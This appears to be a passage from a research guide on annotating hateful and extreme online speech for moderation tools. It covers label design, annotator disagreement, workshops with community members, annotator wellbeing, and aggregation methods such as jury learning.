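| Derogatory passages | 4,774 | 2,643 | 2,225 | 3,389 |
| Exclusionary passages | 115 | 2,340 | 1,422 | 1,024 |
| Dangerous passages | 220 | 16 | 1,361 | 768 |
| Alpha | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the German team's count of 16 dangerous passages to stricter regulation of speech in Germany, but the team's caution in using the label is at least as plausible an explanation. Fact-checkers in India had no more information about authors, yet they used the label 1,361 times. When a colleague labelled those Indian passages again without seeing the original labels, the two annotators agreed on only about 5% of them. A definition should not depend on facts that annotators cannot see. If partners think the author's influence matters, the project can record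 a rough range for the author's number of followers, or drop the condition.

Fact-checkers relabelled about half of the dataset in this way. The next table shows how often they agreed with the original label and how many passages of each type a multilingual model found after training on data from all four countries.

| Label | Passages | Second fact-checker agreed | Model found |
|---|---|---|---|
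| Derogatory | 13,031 | 78% | 85% |
| Exclusionary | 4,901 | 40% | 55% |
| Dangerous | 2,365 | 19% | 50% |
| Exclusionary and dangerous merged | 7,266 | 46% | 57% |

Maronikolakis and colleagues report their model results as F1 scores, but the figures look like recall. In their results for Germany, a baseline that labels every passage derogatory scores 100 for that category. Its F1 would be about 69, because only 53% of the German passages are derogatory.

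According to *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*, participants agreed "quite easily" on which types of speech to remove. They may have agreed in discussion, but the relabelling figures show less agreement. Even with the two removal categories merged, the second fact-checker chose removal for fewer than half of the passages that the first would have removed, and for only 7% in Brazil. Merging the categories also helped the model only slightly, so its main difficulty was distinguishing derogatory from exclusionary speech.

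The model matched the original labels more often than a second fact-checker did. It was trained on labels by the same people, so it may have learned their habits as well as the definitions. An analysis of its predictions showed that it relied heavily on keywords and the names of marginalised groups.

The task was also unusually hard because the dataset contains no neutral passages. Fact-checkers had to distinguish degrees of extreme speech, without the many easy, harmless cases that can raise agreement in other datasets. Leaving out neutral posts saved them time, but a model trained only on this data has no ordinary posts to learn from, so it can't filter a social media feed by itself.

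### Which groups count as protected

Exclusionary speech, by definition, targets a vulnerable group, so the fact-checkers had to know which groups were vulnerable. In Kenya they disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were vulnerable. These groups make up about 17% and 13% of the population and were in power at the time. One annotator treated them as ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other objected that they were among the largest groups in the country and well represented in positions of power.

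They agreed on a new target label, "large ethnic groups", and relabelled the affected passages, which made up more than half of the Kenyan data. The new label eventually accounted for 45% of all target-group labels in Kenya, so the original list had lacked a suitable option for the country's most common target. A trial with a few hundred Kenyan passages would probably have exposed this gap early enough to avoid the relabelling.

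Fact-checkers in other countries also found gaps. The Brazilians asked for the target label "women", which became the most frequent in their data. The Germans wanted to label refugees separately from immigrants, because people who welcome immigrants for economic reasons may still regard refugees as a burden. The project did not manage to make that change, so the German data can't show whether hostility towards the two groups differs.

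Labelling attacks on politicians was a more basic problem. The researchers had listed politicians only as targets of derogatory speech, so that people could insult the powerful without having their posts removed. A Kenyan fact-checker replied that an attack on a politician could also be an attack on the ethnic group the politician represented. German fact-checkers mentioned Sawsan Chebli, a politician of Palestinian descent and a frequent target of the right, and Indian fact-checkers mentioned Dalit and Muslim politicians. The researchers advised them to label such attacks as exclusionary and to select the community as the target. This protects criticism of politicians without exempting racist abuse from the rules, but annotators have to judge whether an insult is about the politician's office or community.

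An Indian fact-checker asked whether attacks on a right-wing group in Kerala were exclusionary, since the group was a numerical minority there. The researchers immediately said no, because the group spread dehumanising language. Their answer is consistent with the scheme, but their reason is poor, because the definition doesn't mention how targets behave. A written rule that political allegiance is not a protected characteristic would have led to the same answer, and would have applied equally to the group's communist opponents.

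These cases reflect a disagreement about whether label definitions should take power into account. A definition that does so reflects the greater danger that hostile speech poses to people who already face violence or discrimination. However, the same sentence can then get different labels depending on its target, and annotators must keep up with who holds power in each place. A definition that treats all ethnic groups alike is easier to apply and to defend as impartial, but it can equate an insult to a ruling group with a threat to a persecuted one. One option is to label the target and the type of attack separately, and let partners decide afterwards which combinations the tool should act on. If power changes hands, they can revise the rule without relabelling every post.

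### How fine the labels should be

The Kenyan and Brazilian additions made the labels fit people's experience better. Some participants in AI4Dignity also wanted to divide the severity categories, but a finer label that works in one country can be wrong for another. One proposal was a label for speech that excludes others by celebrating the dominant group. Duncan Omanga, the project's academic expert on Kenya, objected that glorifying one's own ethnic group was a normal part of Kenyan elections.

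Finer labels also take more time to apply, which matters when the annotators are activists with other jobs. Uli's plan for each language was to have one person label 6,400 posts and three people label each of another 1,600, which makes 11,200 sets of answers. If one more question takes ten seconds, it adds about 31 hours of work per language.

Each extra category also leaves fewer examples for the others. Maronikolakis and colleagues used 80% of the passages for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Split this way, the 16 dangerous passages from Germany would provide about 13 for training and one or two for testing, so the model's score for that category would depend largely on chance.

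Researchers can merge fine labels later, but to split a coarse one they have to reread the posts. Combining exclusionary and dangerous speech in XTREMESPEECH would take only a few minutes, while finding the threats among the posts marked "yes" in Uli would take weeks. Detailed labels are therefore attractive as long as annotators can apply them reliably.

Annotators can agree better on a question with more categories. XTREMESPEECH's fact-checkers chose the target from a list of about ten groups and severity from only three degrees, but they agreed much better on the target. Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.69 for the target and 0.23 for severity. The target is often visible in the text, while rating severity requires a judgement about consequences. Visible features can also be difficult to agree on, however, and Uli's annotators agreed less about explicit language in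 English than about the narrow question.

One compromise is to ask every annotator whether a post is harmful and request details only if they answer yes. If a fifth of the posts are harmful, the extra ten seconds per post add about 6 hours instead of 31. But an annotator who wrongly answers no never sees the detailed questions.

Some detail can go into a word list instead of the label definitions. After the original project, Tattle kept expanding the slur list that grew out of Uli. According to *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, the list had more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each term is, whether people use it casually, why it is problematic and which categories it belongs to, such as caste or religion. Describing 650 terms closely is far less work than describing more than 23,000 posts. The list can't capture abuse in ordinary words,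 but partners can use it to record distinctions that would slow down every annotator.

*Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation* recommends a simpler labelling scheme when the main decision is whether to remove a post, and finer categories for research or counterspeech. This seems sensible. Partners can test each proposed category by asking what the tool would do differently because of it. A browser filter that hides threats and insults in the same way doesn't need to tell them apart unless it also offers to help the user report threats to the police.

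## Running the annotation sessions

Even a scheme with two yes-or-no questions needs people who read the questions in the same way. An organiser might plan the work in four stages:

1. **Briefing.** Organisers explain what the tool is for, what the posts contain, and how to skip a post or leave the project.
2. **Trial round.** Annotators label a small set separately, discuss it and revise the guide, much as partners do when they draft a definition.
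3. **Independent labelling.** Annotators label new posts alone. Some posts go to several people so that organisers can measure agreement.
4. **Follow-up.** Regular meetings deal with new problems, and organisers ask how people are coping.

Annotators discuss only a small part of the data, but the discussion influences how the rest is labelled. *Psychiatry on Twitter* describes two psychiatrists who trained on 157 tweets, labelled another 319 separately to measure their agreement, and then discussed the main disagreements. One expert labelled 2,771 more tweets alone. This saved time, but about nine tenths of the final dataset depended on one person's judgement.

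For ALTO, Zhang and colleagues met their annotators after each of the first two batches. The guide had not made clear how to label posts that used a slur for women to insult a man. The group decided that such posts were about gender but usually weren't gender-based violence, except when the slur was extreme enough to distress women who read it.

Follow-up meetings can also catch annotators' habits that a single training day would miss. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, describe weekly meetings led by an expert who had reviewed each annotator's labels beforehand. These meetings correct repeated mistakes early, but they also pull annotators towards the expert's interpretation.

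Some projects spend more time on annotation than most charities could. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which rated how online texts treat the people and topics they mention, four temporary workers spent about 20 hours a week on annotation for eight weeks. They refined definitions with the researchers in group sessions and labelled texts alone between sessions.

### What discussion adds and what it costs

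Discussion can give an annotator a reason they would not have thought of alone. In a workshop Gao and colleagues held on news coverage of gender-related violence, a group read a Cuban article that mentioned "several machete blows" in the killing of a young woman in a poor settlement. One participant had labelled the phrase sensationalism. Another pointed out that naming a weapon people associate with poverty also marks the whole community as violent, and that reports often treat guns differently. The first participant then decided the phrase was also "othering", meaning it presented a group of people as alien.

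But people also change their answers for bad reasons. If the head of a charity speaks first and calls a post harmless, a new volunteer may agree without being persuaded. Suppose two annotators disagree on 2 posts out of 10 and have an alpha of 0.55, as in the earlier example. If one gives in on both, alpha rises to 1, although neither understands the definition any better. Organisers should therefore calculate agreement from the answers people gave before the discussion.

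Some deference is reasonable. Participants in one of Gao and colleagues' groups checked with a journalist before making claims about newsroom practice. A journalist can explain that a phrase is standard, but that doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

A few precautions take little effort. Everyone can submit labels before anyone speaks, and the software can keep both the first answer and any revised one. The most junior people can speak first, and the facilitator can ask for the reasons behind a minority answer before the group tries to settle on a label. None of the projects above compared these precautions with open discussion, so it is uncertain how much they help.

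Organisers can also influence labels before any discussion begins. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study in which people answered questions about their own experience, including of marginalisation, before they judged potentially hateful posts. The range of labels widened, so the questions seem to have brought out differences between people. The paper warns that someone could use such an exercise to manufacture the labels they wanted.

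### Workshops on news about feminicide

Gao and colleagues give one of the fullest published accounts of annotation as a group activity. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers. They labelled good and bad practices in news reports, such as giving a helpline number or blaming the victim. Gao and colleagues had drafted the list of practices from existing reporting guidelines and presented it as a starting point.

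Fifty people came to the first workshop, which was held online. About 60% joined in Spanish, 32% in English and 8% in Portuguese. After introductory talks with live interpretation, they split into single-language groups of five to ten. Each person read and labelled one to three articles, and the group then compared labels.

Translating the annotation scheme into Spanish caused problems. The researchers had written it in English, with "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. Participants understood the Spanish version as "crimen pasional" (crime of passion), a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. The scheme had a separate label for excusing the perpetrator, so Spanish and English annotators could have used the same label for different things. Taking examples from newspapers in each language would avoid some of this confusion. For the later workshops, participants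 contributed recent articles from their own regions.

Participants disagreed about what good reporting is, a larger problem that better translation would not have solved. Some thought an article should give the exact location of a killing and others did not, partly because countries document crimes differently. Reporting guidelines also conflict. Some newsrooms name victims to honour their memory, while Korean media usually leave names out to protect families. Naming the dead is taboo among the Apache and some Aboriginal groups in Australia. A label that treated naming as always good or always bad would therefore be wrong for some communities. A majority vote would have let Spanish speakers decide for everyone else.

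Gao and colleagues responded by "bounding" the context, which means deciding what experience annotators need to share to label a particular dataset together. They held a two-hour workshop in Spanish for 31 people in May 2025 and another in English for 14 people in July. They grouped participants by country or region, with three to five people in each group.

This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and the groups could draw on shared history and similar news coverage. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most spoke English as a second language. They could explain how their countries differed but struggled to turn this into common categories, so sharing a second language evidently didn't give them enough shared context. A participant from Egypt added that English-language reports there are usually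 more progressive than Arabic ones, so a scheme based on English articles would miss part of the problem.

Each group aimed for a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough to build a tool for one context. Participants don't have to believe a category is right everywhere. For instance, journalists could agree to mark exact addresses as harmful in a tool for their own newsroom, while activists who map killings continue to record addresses. This seems a sensible way to get a usable scheme without claiming it is universal, though it could still conceal who gave way to whom. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction. A group of charity staff and platform employees would probably find agreement harder.

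Participants changed the scheme, or proposed changes to it, in several ways.

| What participants noticed | Where | Change or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures also frame a story | First workshop | Annotators label images as well as text |
| Passive sentences can excuse the killer | First workshop | A new category |
| A killer's job can lend him prestige, and reports may use links to drug trafficking to justify a killing | Mexican group | Labels for how articles portray perpetrators |
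| Naming a weapon can stigmatise a poor area | Caribbean group | A broader definition of "othering" |
| Articles can give too much detail about a killing | European group | A category for excess detail, separate from sensationalism |
| Terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death" matter in some places | English workshop | Attention to culturally specific terms |

The category for excess detail was a difficult choice. One researcher in the European group found the article's account of the murder excessive, but said details of stalking and threats had helped her piece together a pattern of control. If annotators marked down every detailed report, they would penalise some that expose such a pattern.

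After the workshops, 28 people continued labelling independently, 18 in Spanish and 10 in English. Each labelled between 1 and 60 articles, with an average of 15.5, producing about 430 sets of labels. They could ask questions in a group chat, join a weekly video meeting and propose changes on a shared board. They noticed that the collection had few examples of responsible reporting and looked for more. This made the data more useful for training a tool to recognise good reporting, but the proportion of good articles no longer reflects the news.

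The weekly meetings could also make labels less independent, if people discussed an article that a colleague had yet to label. A simple rule would be to discuss an article only after everyone assigned to it has labelled it.

The process was slow: the two later workshops alone took 90 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation, and working in separate languages meant organising everything twice. Gao and colleagues judged the result from transcripts, their own reflections and participants' feedback, which was largely positive. These sources are good evidence that people valued the work and influenced the scheme, but not that the labels were more consistent or would train a better tool.

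### Community members who interpreted gang-related posts

An earlier project in Chicago had annotators label alone and explain their answers afterwards. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two community members with two social-work students. All four labelled 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets were posted by young people who had suggested on Twitter that they had gang connections, and the researchers hoped to build a system that would detect pathways to violence.

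A local violence-prevention organisation chose the community members, a man in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties. They learned to use the software, but the researchers left the labels undefined to learn how people from the community would define them.

The students received much more training. They learned about the area and its gangs, spent a week observing 20 Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts that an expert then reviewed. They also learned a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media, in which an annotator first notes a basic interpretation of the post, then examines its context, including the author, the author's friends and events in the community, before choosing a label.

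The table gives the share of tweets to which each person applied each label.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Community member 1 | Community member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

Much of the disagreement about aggression involved hand gestures. The two groups disagreed on 19% of all tweets, but on 42% of those that showed a gesture. In interviews, the community members distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. The students were no more likely to see aggression when a gesture was present, so adding more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

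When the groups disagreed about substance use in a picture that showed a joint, the students had nearly always applied the label, so the community members were not simply quicker to see trouble. The community members also recognised things that a written guide was unlikely to cover. One identified a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, which helped her label the post as loss.

Community members' greater knowledge doesn't make all their labels correct. They disagreed with each other about aggression in 13% of tweets and admitted to choosing some labels by accident. Speed may have been a cause, since they usually finished the whole set within 48 hours of receiving it. Patton and colleagues also suggest that community members and students feared different mistakes. A missed threat could lead to the death of someone a community member knows, while students may have worried more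 about reinforcing stereotypes. A false label of aggression matters too, because police have used social media posts as evidence against young Black men.

In a related project, *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018), young people from the same or a neighbouring community helped settle disagreements between annotators. This takes less of the young people's time, but it would miss cases where outsiders agree on the wrong answer, as the students often did about gestures.

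One way round this is to predict which posts community members would see differently. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model on features of the images to identify tweets on which the two groups would disagree. After only 50 tweets, it reached an F1 of about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. A project could use such a model to choose posts for partners who have little time. However, people had marked the image features by hand, which is a lot of work.

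### Protecting annotators from distressing material

People who know a harm well may find it especially painful to read about. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, a clear way to opt out, mental health resources, and sharing difficult tasks among the team. Annotators on *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, were given only 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. Zhang and colleagues required training in recognising trauma and working in less harmful ways before anyone started on ALTO.

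These projects describe their precautions but do not test them. Most of the evidence comes from professional content moderators, who usually see far more material than a volunteer would.

There is some evidence for **limiting annotators' exposure**. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as people who saw it less often. This suggests keeping some days free of annotation, as well as limiting the number of posts per day. However, the survey asked about content that moderators found distressing, and people who are already struggling may find more content distressing.

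**Softening the text** looks less promising. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divided 80 people into four groups and had them judge 100 comments, half of them hateful. Three groups used software that hid who was being attacked, replaced offensive expressions with milder ones, or did both but let people reveal the original. Mood worsened and tiredness increased in all four groups, with no significant difference between them, although many participants felt that the software had protected them.

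Participants also rated the hateful comments as less severe when the text was altered, with averages of 3.56 to 3.66, compared with 3.94 for the originals. Their accuracy in deciding which comments were hate speech hardly changed. Softened text may therefore be acceptable for a yes-or-no label, but it could distort a scheme that grades severity. The study lasted only an hour, so it can't show whether the software would help over several weeks.

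Park and colleagues cite studies in which blurring images or removing their colour improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. Pleasant pictures and videos during breaks had mixed results, helping people who labelled videos of car accidents but not people who moderated racist, sexist and threatening text.

Content warnings appear to do little to reduce distress. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* cites six experiments in which warnings neither helped nor harmed students in any meaningful way. Organisers still need to warn annotators, because nobody can consent to reading abuse without knowing what the task involves.

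**The right to skip or stop** has a similar justification. None of these studies tests whether it reduces distress, but making a survivor finish a post about an assault like her own would be hard to defend. Skipping affects the data, since people are most likely to skip the worst posts. Koch and colleagues let annotators take breaks and choose "unsure". Adding a separate "skip" button would be better, because researchers could then tell a painful post from an ambiguous one.

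The evidence for **resilience training** is weaker than its results might suggest. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators who were offered a programme at the outsourcing company TaskUs. Symptoms of trauma from other people's suffering did not rise significantly, while burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. Only 131 people had data for the final stage, and the researchers worked for the company. There was also no comparison group, so although the programme may have helped, the moderators might have done equally well without it.

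**Support afterwards** may work best when it includes colleagues. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes an earlier survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress, while those who used mental health services did not. Some moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. People who worried about confidentiality had worse results on every measure. These are only associations, but they are a good reason to offer both a counsellor from outside the partner organisation and time to talk with other annotators. Gao and colleagues' weekly meetings gave people that time, and some used it to talk about personal struggles.

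Support should also continue after the session. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes an experiment in which 123 students read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower two days later, but students with probable post-traumatic stress disorder were more distressed than the others at every check, including one two weeks later. An organiser could contact each annotator a few days after a session, without asking them to explain how they feel or why they skipped a post.

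## Handling disagreement between annotators

After the sessions, a project has several answers for some posts, and many of them conflict. Researchers often merge the answers into one label using an aggregation rule such as majority vote. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation and criticise the habit of treating disagreement as noise to be removed. Some disagreement is noise, though, and nobody benefits from preserving an answer that someone gave by clicking the wrong button. It makes sense to find out why people disagreed before choosing a rule.

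### Finding the cause

In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) summarise an earlier taxonomy that lists sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity as causes of annotator disagreement. The table gives a test for each of four similar causes.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Give the same person the post again some weeks later | They change their answer and can't defend the first one |
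| Unclear guideline | Rewrite the rule and label new posts of the same kind | Agreement rises |
| Missing context | Add the surrounding conversation or the target's role | Answers converge |
| Real difference of view | Compare groups, and ask people to review their own answers | People stand by their answers, and the same people keep taking the same side |

Repeated posts also provide a baseline for the other tests. Suppose two annotators hold the same views, but each accidentally gives the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in ten. They will disagree with each other on 18% of posts (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and each will contradict themselves on 18% of repeated posts. Only disagreement above that level needs another explanation.

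*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives an example of a sentence about autism that is hard to classify without context. The sentences around it show that it refers to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. In a preliminary study, Rizvi also measured how far annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and took the scores as a sign of how difficult the task was. Some annotators who change their answers may be undecided rather than careless.

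A rise in agreement after guidelines are rewritten is also ambiguous. Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement than a short definition did, but their annotators may have just set their own opinions aside. Raumanns and colleagues had students rate the hair in pictures of skin as "none", "some" or "a lot", and many asked for clearer guidelines to reduce disagreement. The researchers took this as a sign that the students had not yet accepted disagreement as legitimate. But the students may have been right, because defining "a lot" in a sentence would probably have settled many cases.

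### A statistical framework for the causes

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat annotation as a form of measurement. In their framework, an annotator's label depends on five things:

label ~ f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

The table applies the symbols to abuse and adds some of the remedies that Chew and colleagues list.

| Component | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
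| μ: the shared view of the post | Nearly everyone considers a death threat abusive | None needed |
| δ: a stable difference in how one person reads this post | An annotator recognises a caste insult that others take for a complaint about benefits | Keep the separate answers |
| β: the difficulty of the post | Sarcasm that could be friendly or hostile | Clarify the guide and ask for reasons |
| ρ: a person's general tendency | One annotator is strict about everything | Hold practice rounds, or adjust for strictness |
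| σ: momentary noise | Someone is tired | Shorten sessions and vary the order of posts |

When a dataset covers only one kind of abuse, it is difficult to separate an annotator's general harshness from their knowledge of that abuse. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains that the Measuring Hate Speech corpus uses a statistical model to estimate how severe each comment is and how lenient each annotator is, then adjusts for the leniency. This helps if one person is simply harsh. But if women rate most posts in a dataset of gendered abuse as more severe than men do, the same adjustment could remove some of the knowledge the project recruited the women for.

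Chew and colleagues tried their framework on a dataset about logic instead of abuse. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote their reasons. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and its reason made sense. They typically accepted about 90% of them.

The researchers then estimated what made acceptance more or less likely. Of the variance their model attributed to four sources, about 49% came from how strict the judges were and 40% from the sentences. Another 10% came from particular pairs of people who tended to accept or reject each other's reasoning, and only 1% from who gave the label. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having several valid interpretations than a single correct answer. That seems too strong, because a strict judge doesn't necessarily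 read a sentence differently, and the sentences accounted for about four times as much variance as the pairs. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, a pair may also agree because they share a bad habit.

Their evidence for momentary noise is weaker still, because it comes from scoring each original label in two ways rather than from having people label the same sentences twice. A partner project could get better evidence by asking several people to label the same posts and then relabel some of them later, but it has to plan this before annotation starts. Four in five Uli posts had only one annotator, so no statistical method can show whether a second annotator would have disagreed.

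### Four ways to label one post

Suppose five annotators judge a joke about a woman journalist's headscarf. The two who are Muslim women call it abusive and the other three do not. A week later, all five stand by their answers.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 of 5 say "abusive" | Not abusive |
| Targeted group's majority | 2 of 2 say "abusive" | Abusive |
| Proportion | 2 / 5 | 0.4 |
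| Jury of 12 with 4 seats for Muslim women | 4 / 12, or 33% | Not abusive |
| Jury of 12 with 8 seats for Muslim women | 8 / 12, or 67% | Abusive |

The jury results depend on other members of each group voting as these five did. A classifier trained on majority-vote labels for many such posts would learn to treat jokes about headscarves as harmless. The proportion of annotators who objected keeps more information, but it doesn't show who they were, and a tool still needs a threshold for hiding posts. A filter would hide the joke at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

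None of these rules is the obvious choice if the project has a prescriptive definition, which all annotators are supposed to apply in the same way. The team should first check whether the definition covers the joke. If it does, some annotators misapplied it, and counting votes would hide the mistake.

A project can postpone the choice by storing each annotator's answers separately, as annotator-level labels. Each row in the file might hold the post's number, a code for the annotator, the answer, any reason given and the version of the guide in use. Researchers can calculate every result in the table from this file if it also records each annotator's group. They can't recover the five answers from a file that contains only "not abusive".

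### Whether identity and attitudes matter

Many projects never collect the data needed to show whether groups of annotators disagree. The 16 annotators in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) were all men, so no way of combining their labels can show how women would have judged the same material.

Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels in more than one way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two studies by Sap and colleagues. In 2019, they found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so some of the problem was missing context. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black language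 but judged posts in African American English more harshly, so telling those annotators about the dialect might not be enough. Munir and colleagues also cite research in which people were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group.

Annotators' attitudes may predict their labels better than demographic categories do. As part of Equally Safe Online, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*. They paid 43 crowd workers, 19 women and 24 men, to relabel 1,600 posts from two existing datasets, with up to 23 answers per post. The workers also completed three questionnaires, which measured right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, cultural conservatism and traditionalism), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism (opposition to feminist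 demands and policies).

People with high authoritarianism scores were more likely than those with moderate scores to call a post sexist, while those with high scores for social dominance or neosexism were less likely to. Men seemed more likely than women to apply the label, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

These findings are shaky. The high-authoritarianism group's estimated odds were about 14 times those of the moderate group, but the plausible range is about 2 to 90, and the group with very high scores showed no significant effect. Alpha was only 0.02, so the workers agreed barely more than they would by chance. Jiang and colleagues mention that crowd workers may give unreliable data, and 43 people are too few to show that gender makes no difference. Still, a project shouldn't assume that ten women will label sexism in the same way.

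*Who and What?* (2026) found that only two annotator characteristics predicted toxicity labels consistently across three divisions of its data: how comfortable the annotator was with seeing the particular post, and whether they thought it should be removed. General attitudes and demographic details predicted the labels less well. The result about removal is less informative than it sounds, because asking whether someone would remove a post is very close to asking whether it is toxic.

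A project could use attitude questionnaires to exclude annotators who are hostile to the targeted group. That may be reasonable when annotators have to apply a partner's definition and some won't, but it would distort the results of a survey of public opinion.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Even when the pool of annotators is varied, only a few of them rate most posts, and those few may not include members of the group a post targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that predicts how members of that group would have rated the post. One model identifies the group a post targets, and another predicts the rating of each annotator who belongs to it. The second model uses the post, the annotator's demographic details and their answers to questions about their experience online.

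Ratings ran from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). A model given no information about the annotators missed the targeted group's average rating by 0.76 points. Fleisig and colleagues reduced the error to 0.59. They also predicted more accurately how much members of the group would disagree with one another, which could help a project decide which posts to send to more annotators.

The system depends on identifying the right group. In a check of 100 posts, it identified exactly the right group or groups for 58 and was at least partly right for 81. The average error for individual ratings was 0.69, but it was more than 1.24 for transgender annotators, so a system meant to recover minority views can be least accurate for one of the minorities that needs it.

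Collecting detailed personal information about annotators also has risks. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists datasets that record annotators' disability, religion or vote in a presidential election. In a charity with six staff, two or three such details could identify someone even in a file without names. Fleisig and colleagues found that they needed only three facts to match the accuracy they got from full demographic information: race, which kinds of social media a person used, and whether the person thought toxic posts were a problem. Their annotators were in the United States, but in a country that persecutes a group, its members may not be safe disclosing even one of these facts.

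### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who builds a tool choose whose predicted opinions count. They used the same data as Fleisig and colleagues, 107,620 comments with five annotators each. The method works as follows:

1. **Learn how each annotator rates.** A model combines the text of a comment with what it has learned about the annotator and the groups they belong to. It works rather like a service that recommends films, except that nobody has rated the new comment yet.
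2. **Choose the jury.** The developer fills 12 seats by characteristics, such as six women and six men.
3. **Draw the jurors.** The system picks annotators at random who fit the description and predicts how each would rate the comment.
4. **Find the verdict.** It averages the 12 predictions. It then repeats the draw with many other juries of the same composition and takes the median result.
5. **Examine the disagreement.** The developer can see how often the juries reached different verdicts and which jurors dissented.

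Taking the median protects the result from the model's errors about a few people, but it doesn't help much if the model is wrong about everyone in the same way.

Jury seats can also depend on the subject. Gordon and colleagues imagine a news site whose users agree to give women four seats when an article is about women's rights. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 2.0 from Muslim women and 0.4 from everyone else, and any comment above 1 counts as toxic. A 12-person jury with four Muslim women gives (4 × 2.0 + 8 × 0.4) / 12, or 0.93, so the comment passes. With five, the average is 1.07 and the comment is toxic. A human should probably review a comment when changing one seat would reverse the decision.

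A standard classifier was off by an average of 0.90 points when predicting individual annotators' ratings, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the prediction error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for a fictional platform, and analysed the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the pool behind the original data, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but the study does not show that the new decisions were better. No community used the system or was affected by its decisions.

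### Objections to giving groups more say

Reserving a seat on an annotation jury for "a Muslim woman" suggests that any Muslim woman could fill it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing members of a group with outsiders misses the variety of opinion inside the group. Some people use a slur about themselves with affection, while others in the same community never want to read it.

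Jury learning partly meets this objection because it models individuals. When Gordon and colleagues removed the information about individuals and kept only their group membership, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. People evidently differed a good deal from others in the same groups. However, the method still needs groups to fill the jury seats, and the developer chooses those groups.

Having too few annotators from the targeted group is a harder problem. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses a hate speech dataset with about four annotators per text. If four annotators are assigned to each text at random, a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators will be missing from about 66% of texts (0.9 to the power of 4). Even when a text has two annotators from the targeted group, an evenly split group can look unanimous. If exactly half of Muslim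 women would find the headscarf joke abusive, two chosen at random will both call it abusive a quarter of the time.

The best remedy is to assign posts about a targeted group to annotators from that group, and to have more of its members label disputed cases. This takes up their time and exposes them to more abuse. A model can fill some gaps using information from similar annotators, but this may erase a small group's distinctive views. Gordon and colleagues' software does not let developers include a group with too few annotators in the data, and prompts them to collect more data.

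A tool has to do something with each post even when annotators disagree, but it doesn't have to treat all disputed posts alike. A browser plugin could hide posts that nearly everyone considers abusive and blur those that only the targeted group does, with a button to reveal them. It could also let users choose which annotators' judgments it follows. A platform-wide filter is more constrained, because one group's preferences would determine what everyone else can read.

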